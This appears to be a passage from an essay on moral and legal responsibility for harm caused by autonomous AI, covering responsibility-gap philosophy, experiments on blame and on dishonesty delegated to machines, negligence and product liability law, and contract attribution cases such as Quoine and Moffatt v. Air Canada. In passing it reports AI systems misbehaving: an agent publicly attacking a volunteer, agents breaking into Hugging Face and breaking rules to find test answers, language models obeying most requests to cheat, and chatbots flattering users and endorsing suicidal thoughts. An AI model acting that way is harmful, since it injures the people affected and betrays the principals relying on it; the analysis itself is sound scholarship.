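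Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their version, which Santoni de Sio had worked out with Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The system includes the people and organisations around the machine, so they can do some of the responding. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and is able to live up to that role.

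Neither condition requires anyone to watch every action. A driverless car could meet both conditions on a dedicated lane with signs it can read and little unpredictable traffic. A system that reprograms itself might not, because its behaviour could drift away from the reasons of its designers and users.

The imaginary discount-code task from the previous section meets both conditions fairly well. Priya made the system respond to the accounts department's reasons by rejecting Claude Code's first plan, and she knew enough about the task to answer for the result. In the crabby-rathbun case, nothing in the setup responded to the reasons against publicly attacking a volunteer. Tracing is less clear, because the operator could have stopped the agent but may not have understood what it was likely to do.

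This is a more useful standard for designers than a general demand for human control, but it is less useful for deciding whom to blame after a failure. If no one in the chain knew enough to satisfy tracing, the culpability gap remains, unless someone is to blame for deploying the system without such a person. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count as relevant. A recommender that responds well to an advertiser's reasons may respond badly to a parent's.

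### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap exists. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People who suffer harm look for someone to blame, but they also ask for explanations and demand changes, which they can do even if nobody predicted the harm. A flexible practice can still be unfair. People may blame whoever was nearest to the machine, which is the sort of injustice that worried Matthias.

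Peter Königs (2022) asked people who believe there is a responsibility gap to specify when it occurs and why it would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that it would be bad because, if people can always excuse themselves, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. A law that makes companies pay for harm regardless of fault could reduce the first two problems without blaming anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond that rich companies can easily afford to pay, and that public shaming sometimes works better. Settling this would take evidence about how companies behave.

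In 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the responsibility gap with a "control gap". They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, its manufacturer or a regulator. They think the real problem is a machine that poses more risk than is morally acceptable because it does not control its behaviour as well as it should. This fits the evidence about current systems better than Matthias's version does, because developers can measure and reduce the rate at which a model cheats even if they cannot predict each case. However, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which raises the dispute about bridges again. The families of the soldiers killed in Sparrow's example might also not be satisfied to hear that the weapon's error rate was within limits.

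Trystan Goetze, who raised the problem of automated loan decisions, suggests that people who build autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even when the builders are not at fault. He calls their connection to the system "moral entanglement". Parents do something similar when they apologise for a window their child broke and offer to pay for it. Matthias could accept this proposal, since he asked for a way to deal with the gap, and an apology from someone who is not to blame does not show that anyone is. The proposal also depends on people being willing to come forward. The operator of crabby-rathbun gave Shambaugh an explanation but did not give a name.

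### How people judge and behave in experiments

Psychologists have tested how people without philosophical training assign responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read about a fictional user, Henry Brown, and an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. About 50 to 80 people read each version of the story. Participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, and answered similar questions about blame and foresight.

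| Version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had skipped safety tests | 73.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 |
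| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, story describes the AI as two parts | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | 25.0 | not mentioned |

People rated the user as more of a cause than the AI when he dictated the goal and the means, but rated the AI as more of a cause when it chose the means. Blame followed the same pattern. When the user dictated both, he was rated 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the AI chose the means, the user was rated 49.7 and the AI 73.7. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People were stricter with humans, however. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered a man to hack the bank and he did it, people rated the man as more of a cause than the AI.

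Mentioning the developer lowered the user's rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against a responsibility gap, because people still held a human causally responsible. But it is evidence only that people do not see a gap. Matthias argued that blaming manufacturers would be unfair, not that people would stop doing it, so a survey cannot refute his argument.

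The ratings are also a poor guide to what anyone deserves. In the version with the developer, the user left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. That should have raised his rating if it had any effect, but his rating fell. It fell further, to 25.0, when the story described the AI as a language model and a separate tool, although the user had done nothing different. These judgements can still have practical effects because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense. Their results suggest that a company could draw attention away from a user, or from itself, by how it describes a system.

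Delegating to a machine also changes what people are willing to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested honesty by showing participants ten die rolls and paying them one US cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six would get 60. The study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with one of three ways of instructing the machine.

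About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, and to about 50% among those who trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, some of them dishonest. Only about 15% were honest in the last group, who turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The rates were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. The researchers had to define cheating differently for each method, but the main results held when they compared the reported rolls directly.

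The result was different when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die task, and they were no more likely to ask it of a machine than of a human. In another task, people reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. There they asked machines for slightly more cheating, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. The agents' behavior differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a human assistant who refuses dishonest requests is a safeguard, and replacing that person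 with a machine that obeys removes it.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people do not have to spell it out. But the dial in their die task was not really vague, since the only way to make more money from the same rolls was to lie about them. Henry Brown's request for money was different, because the AI could have met it legally. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" gives up control over the details but knows well enough what the machine will do. Even where the instruction really is vague, a person who chose it to avoid knowing the details is in much the same position as John would be if he had thrown away the treadmill's manual.

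## Negligence, defective products and the defence that the AI acted alone

A civil court can order someone to pay for an injury without deciding whether they deserve blame in the philosophers' sense. In negligence, which covers most accidental harm between strangers, liability depends on whether the defendant was less careful than they should have been. Under product liability rules, a defendant can be liable simply because a product was unsafe. Defendants may answer either kind of claim by pointing out that the machine acted on its own. In negligence cases this sometimes helps, though less often than Matthias's argument might suggest.

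### The four steps of a negligence claim

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant suing for negligence in England has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, caused the loss by doing so, and could have foreseen loss of that kind. California's courts require much the same proof.

An AI system's autonomy makes little difference to who owes a duty of care. A radiologist owes her patient that duty whether or not she uses AI to read a scan. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose July 2026 statement A&O Shearman summarises, thinks the firm behind a scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty too, but only if it knew or had reason to know that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee.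 When deciding whether a duty exists, the range of things a model can do therefore protects its developer more than the model's autonomy does.

In the Taskforce's view, a developer that has kept some control over its product by sending out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman's lawyers point out that a firm might therefore stop fixing its product to avoid liability, but they expect the fear of a lawsuit over an unfixed product to outweigh that incentive.

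Contracts then determine which company in the supply chain ends up paying. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, says in a model bill for US states that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that build on their models. Those businesses can do little to test the model itself.

Breach, the second step, means falling short of what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A court judges people's conduct, including whether they allowed for the machine's independence. The Taskforce thinks a professional who does not oversee an AI system's output at all is likely to be negligent. But it also thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using a tool that would have found a cancer, so more human intervention does not always count as more care.

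According to an essay in the magazine Noema, American developers are liable only if they left out a well-established precaution and the claimant can prove that it would have prevented the injury. A company that did all the usual testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This may overstate the protection developers have, because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless, as an American court did in 1932 with tugboats that carried no radios.

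### Proving the cause when nobody can explain the output

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The Law Commission points out that this may be hard to prove when nobody knows why a system produced a particular output. A&O Shearman reports one possible solution from the Taskforce's statement, which is to run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results.

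Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent ordering medicines for a care home orders a dangerous dose, and that the developer had carelessly left out a dosage check. Experts recreate the situation 1,000 times without the check and 1,000 times with it. The dangerous order appears 10 times without the check and four times with it, so the check would have prevented about (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of such orders. An English civil court need only find that the missing check more likely than not caused the harm, so the claimant has a good argument. If the dangerous order had appeared six times with the check, the figure would be 40%, and the claim could fail even though the developer had been careless.

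Judges are often wary of deciding what happened to one person from statistics alone. The calculation also assumes that the check never introduces new errors. The experts need the same version of the system, which is feasible for a model with fixed parameters if the developer kept a copy, but much harder for a recommender that changes every minute.

English courts can help claimants who have gaps in their evidence. If a company failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, a judge can draw conclusions in the claimant's favour. In *Fairchild* (2002), medical science could not establish which employer's carelessness had caused workers' asbestos-related disease, and the court accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another approach for cases where several parties each carelessly contributed to one injury,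 though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. In such cases, a material contribution by the defendant can be enough. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI, but no English court seems to have decided the point.

The machine's independence is most likely to help a defendant at the last step, foreseeability. A developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did, or that the system's decision was an intervening cause, a separate event that broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the injury.

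### The cleaning robot

The Law Commission tests the foreseeability argument on an imaginary household robot that cleans and does small repairs without anyone directing or watching it. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They followed every applicable standard, and the robot never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out whether it misidentified the child as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

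The makers would argue that they could not have foreseen this, and they would probably lose. Under English law, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to prove that the exact mechanism was foreseeable. The makers could probably have foreseen that a machine moving around the same floor as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The child's lawyers would not need to rely on either of the two very different explanations of the robot's behaviour to show that the harm was foreseeable.

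The claim can still fail at breach, because makers who took all reasonable precautions were not negligent. In English law, a claim failed this way in 1951, when the House of Lords ruled against a woman hit by a cricket ball on the road outside a ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again, but the risk was so small that the club was not negligent in carrying on.

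A robot maker is in a weaker position than the cricket club because it sells so many robots. Suppose each robot in a home with an infant has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring the child in a year. The family could reasonably ignore a risk that small. A company with 500,000 robots in such homes should expect about five injured children a year. If a softer arm costing £2 would prevent four of the five injuries, the company would have to explain why it had not spent £1 million on softer arms. Matthias dismissed such statistics as no help in settling who is responsible, but they could decide a negligence case.

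The Law Commission also sees a problem for defendants. People expect learned systems to do unexpected things, so almost any harm these systems cause might count as foreseeable. If courts took that view, foreseeability would hardly limit liability, and most cases would depend on whether the defendant had been careful enough.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The Taskforce's statement, published on 7 July 2026, covers harm that nobody intended. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how much supervision people gave it or should have given it.

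Developers are much less likely to be liable when a person misuses their system. The Taskforce compares them to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that somebody may use a knife in a crime but is not normally liable for the injury, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer or deployer would be in a similar position unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or unless they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

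A victim can sue a criminal but not an AI. If the AI's decision broke the chain of causation as the criminal's does, and so excused everyone behind the AI, the victim might have nobody to claim from. This is a reason to treat the two decisions differently, even though they are alike in some ways.

A&O Shearman's lawyers doubt the comparison with knives, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage. They also cite a 2021 case about a shipbroker who sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held only that the claim against the broker was arguable, but this suggests that somebody who creates a danger cannot always rely on another person's later wrongdoing as a defence.

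Law firms have read the passage on autonomy differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That simplifies the Taskforce's wording, which makes an exception for unforeseeable acts. Very autonomous systems may produce more such acts. A&O Shearman notes the Taskforce's admission that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

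The exception also depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Few people could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face in particular, but researchers had already documented many times that agents break rules to find the answers to a test. If a court uses the broader description, every published failure makes the next one more foreseeable and the exception harder for developers to use.

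Some defendants can be liable without having been careless. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot escape by handing the work to somebody else. A National Health Service trust that used an outside company's diagnostic AI could therefore be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. A claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

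The statement does not bind any court. Barristers drafted it, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce. As Whittaker points out, courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, so judges will probably take this one seriously. But few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts, and "highly likely" is a prediction by experts about how judges will decide such claims.

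### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

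The section does not affect other defences. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people or organisations were at fault.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for members before their final vote, describes a hypothetical case. XYZ Corp. sells navigation software for driverless cars as thoroughly tested, but it skipped several safety procedures to save money and never properly tested the software on construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. XYZ owed the public a duty of care, and a reasonable company would have done the tests. Better software would have prevented the collision, and road closures are foreseeable. XYZ could still try to reduce what it pays by arguing that the carmaker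 should have fitted a manual override, but it could not argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that ended XYZ's responsibility.

The section would make less difference if XYZ had tested the software carefully, including on road closures. XYZ could then argue that it had been careful and that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The section appears to allow both arguments because, although they rest partly on the software's unpredictability, neither depends on its autonomy alone.

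The scope of the ban is therefore uncertain. According to the analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the Senate had just added the wording that lets them present evidence on foreseeability. Courts generally follow a statute's text over legislators' descriptions of it, so defendants can probably still make that argument. The ban does stop them from claiming that the AI's independence is a sufficient defence by itself.

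The bill's two sponsors worried about delay. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, argued that families should not have to wait decades for courts to settle who is responsible. It said courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the product liability laws that apply to a corner shop. Both sponsors also objected to companies that profit from a machine designed to act autonomously and then blame the machine.

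TechNet, an association of technology executives, feared that the bill would amount to strict liability for any harm associated with AI. It complained that courts would no longer hear important arguments about foreseeability, careful design and mistakes by users. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the bill premature because it restricted defences before anyone had settled when claimants could sue. It predicted that the bill would discourage investment.

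In *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged. It removed only a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed anyway. This is a good answer on strict liability, and the Senate's amendment made it stronger. It also makes the law look less important, because banning a losing argument changes few results. The committee expected the ban to matter more in future cases, when an AI does something its owner did not want and that nobody can trace to a design choice.

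The Assembly first passed the bill by 70 votes to 1. No reported ruling appears to have applied the section in its first eleven months. Before it took effect, companies facing claims over AI mostly used other defences, such as free speech, a federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, and the argument that the claimant had not proved every element of the claim.

### Liability without fault in Europe

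The family of the child whom the cleaning robot injured might not have to prove negligence if they sued under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and most people would expect a cleaning robot not to injure an infant. However, the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. If the same company's AI injured someone by giving dangerous advice through an app, the victim would probably have to prove negligence to get compensation. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the Act should cover software on its own.

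The European Union has already decided that question in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which treats software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains, and injured people can claim for psychological harm as well as physical injury and damage to property. They cannot claim for damage to their reputation, so the directive would not have covered the blog post about Shambaugh unless the post had caused him a medically recognised psychological injury.

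Under Article 7 of the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company that sold Matthias's lift therefore could not avoid liability by proving that the lift had learned by itself to strand people.

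A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The makers in Matthias's account give up control when they hand over the operating manual, but a company that can still change a product over the internet has some control left, and under the directive it remains liable for such defects.

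The directive also reduces what the victim must prove. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, causation or both are likely, and the court will then presume them. The company can rebut these presumptions. These rules would help the robot's victim a great deal, since nobody could explain what the robot did.

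A careful developer's best remaining defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow discovery when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. This covers all the knowledge available in the world, so the defence does not succeed just because the company's own staff missed the fault. Suppose the cleaning robot mistakes an infant for rubbish once in ten million hours. Its makers might never see this in testing, but a claimant could reply that more tests with existing methods would have revealed it. It is unclear whether a fault counts as undiscoverable if the only obstacle to finding it was the impractical amount of testing required.

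Member states have some freedom to drop or limit this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumptions easier to use, although the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the threshold for using them.

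All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. By late summer, Reed Smith had found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts there should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

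In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim that someone's carelessness led an AI system to produce harmful output or fail to produce an output. The Future of Life Institute explained that victims usually have to prove damage, fault and the link between them, but AI can make the evidence inaccessible. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume the causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside product liability, such as those over unfair hiring decisions, therefore still depend largely on national rules about proof, along with other EU laws.

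### Chatbots as defective designs

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. An early ruling came in May 2025 in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she accused Character.AI of programming its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies argued, among other things, that the Constitution protected the chatbots' output as free speech.

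Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. A trial judge's decision at an early stage does not bind other courts, so the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, was premature in welcoming the ruling as a "tidal shift" for developers. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

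The cases against OpenAI are more directly about how a developer trains a model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their son Adam. In their amended complaint, they claim both strict product liability and negligence for a defective design, and allege that OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o features that encouraged dependence, including a memory for personal details and a tendency to flatter and agree. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI later withdrew for excessive flattery, so that update cannot have caused his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and has blamed the user's misuse of ChatGPT rather than the model acting by itself.

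California has two tests for a defective design, and a claim about training fits the second. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, a jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and can consider whether a safer design was feasible. If a company could have given users' approval less weight in the reward without making the product much less useful, the weight it chose might count as a defect. That choice was part of the design, so it would not matter that no employee supervised the conversation.

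Causation would still be difficult to prove. The claimants have to connect a choice that affected millions of conversations to one person's death, which may have had several causes. The company may also reply that the content of the answers hurt the user, and Judge Conway's ruling did not cover content. Claimants who also plead negligence still have a claim if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, but they then have to prove that the company was careless.

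In February 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order coordinated the cases without deciding whether ChatGPT is defective or even a product. More suits have followed. In June, Kristie Carrier brought similar claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of Alice Carrier in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Altman, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first such lawsuit by a US state.

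Legislators could decide what counts as a product before the courts do. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would designate the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that a developer could not leave its business customers to bear the whole cost. At the end of September 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

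## Treating a machine's contracts, statements and decisions as a person's own

Negligence and product liability claims start from an injury or a loss, but many disputes about machines arise from something a machine appeared to do on somebody's behalf, such as ordering goods, promising a refund or turning down a job applicant. A court then has to decide whose order, promise or refusal it was. Lawyers call this attribution, and it is separate from whether anyone was at fault.

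The practice of attributing a machine's acts to its owner is older than computers. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning considered a driver who puts money into an automatic ticket machine at a car park. The owner makes an offer by setting up the machine ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. This forms a contract even if the owner is asleep and no employee knows that the driver has arrived, however careful or careless the owner has been. Like ticket machines, AI systems have no legal personality, so what they do can be a legal act only if it counts as the act of a person or organisation.

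### Orders that nobody placed

The fullest set of rules for contracts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, but more than 90 countries have enacted the commission's earlier model law on electronic commerce.

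Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it or intervened in making it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for deciding whose act something is. If they haven't, the act is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't have to know what the system is doing, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

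Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to restock, and the agent orders 40,000 phone cases instead of 400. The order is the shop's, not that of the company hosting the agent. The shop may have a separate claim against that company, which the model law leaves to other rules.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, might still free the shop from the order. The wholesaler cannot rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A wholesaler who has sold the shop 400 cases a month for years should probably have realized that the order was unexpected. If the agent had ordered 600, the wholesaler would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop would have to pay. The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail, because a buyer who has read about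 such orders will find it harder to argue that it could not have expected one.

The drafters considered adding a rule about what a party knows or intends when only a machine has acted. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which it had used it. They dropped the rule and left the matter to judges. They also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" when describing these systems, so as not to imply that a machine has a will of its own.

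Businesses can settle some of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

### Looking for a state of mind behind a trade

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows why the missing rule matters. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed almost no human attention. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. Quoine's program lost access to outside prices, and the number of available orders fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with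 borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2's program had offered it because the company's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price for when there were too few orders to calculate a better one. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

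Nobody on either side had known that the trades would happen or on what terms, but the majority of four judges held that the trades were binding contracts because everyone involved had chosen to trade through programs. The majority drew on an English case from 2007 in which insurers were bound by policies their software had issued without their knowledge.

Quoine mainly argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. The majority thought that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term.

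The judges also considered what B2C2 had known, in case they were wrong about that. Because a program knows nothing, they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, had been thinking. They asked whether he had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court would also have counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, but he heard of the problem only the morning after the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

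Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen himself had answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody else had yet relied on them. The majority replied that the parties had agreed to trade without a chance to review each bargain, and that a court should not add one afterwards.

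Article 8 of the model law might not have changed the result. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But whether B2C2 should have known this depends on whether a judge imagines a trader watching the screen, as Mance did, or considers only what the people at B2C2, who were not watching, had reason to know.

### A policy that learned its own prices

The majority's method depended on B2C2's program being deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The judges took this to mean that the program did exactly what its programmer told it to do. Both were true of B2C2's program, and anyone could find the number 10 in the code and ask Boonen why he put it there.

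A trained neural network can be deterministic even though no programmer chose its results. If its parameters are fixed and the software always picks the most likely output, the same input will normally produce the same result. A hand-written program that picks one of three prices at random is not deterministic, but its author can still explain all three. The court's method depends on whether a person chose the behaviour, and determinism is a poor test of that.

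Suppose a firm trains a trading policy in simulated markets, with profit as the reward. Some simulations include breakdowns, and the policy learns to quote absurd prices whenever orders run low, because buyers who are forced to trade sometimes pay them. The firm could lose the contracts if a programmer had written this strategy to exploit other people's mistakes, but the majority's test might let it keep the money if the strategy came from training and nobody at the firm had thought of it. That would give firms a reason to let training find such strategies instead of programming them.

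The test partly protects against this because it also covers whoever runs the program. If staff see the pattern in the trading records and leave the policy running, the firm has the relevant knowledge. Deliberately not looking would not help the firm, because Singapore's courts treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A court could also decide that the engineers should have foreseen the problem when they chose the reward, but the firm would then lose only if it had also acted unconscionably. However, an engineer who honestly never thought of breakdowns, at a firm with little supervision, might not have the relevant knowledge.

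The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own", and the appeal did not settle the point. Mance's test would apply unchanged to a learned policy, since it does not depend on what the programmer was thinking. But it would leave traders less certain that a completed trade would stand.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the week, but the airline refused to refund the difference between the full and reduced fares.

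In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that it made no difference whether the words came from a chatbot or a fixed page. The tribunal decided this without knowing whether an employee had written the answer in advance or software had composed it.

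Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so besides attributing the chatbot's statements to Air Canada, the tribunal had to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did find this, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

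Suppose Air Canada had tested its chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares and corrected every mistake it found, but the chatbot had then given Moffatt a wrong answer that the testing had missed. The words would still have been the airline's, but Moffatt might have had trouble proving carelessness, and would then have needed another kind of claim, such as breach of contract. The decision is a weak guide to how much testing is enough, because Air Canada gave no information about what sort of chatbot it was using and a small-claims ruling does not bind the courts.

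### Software that screens job applicants

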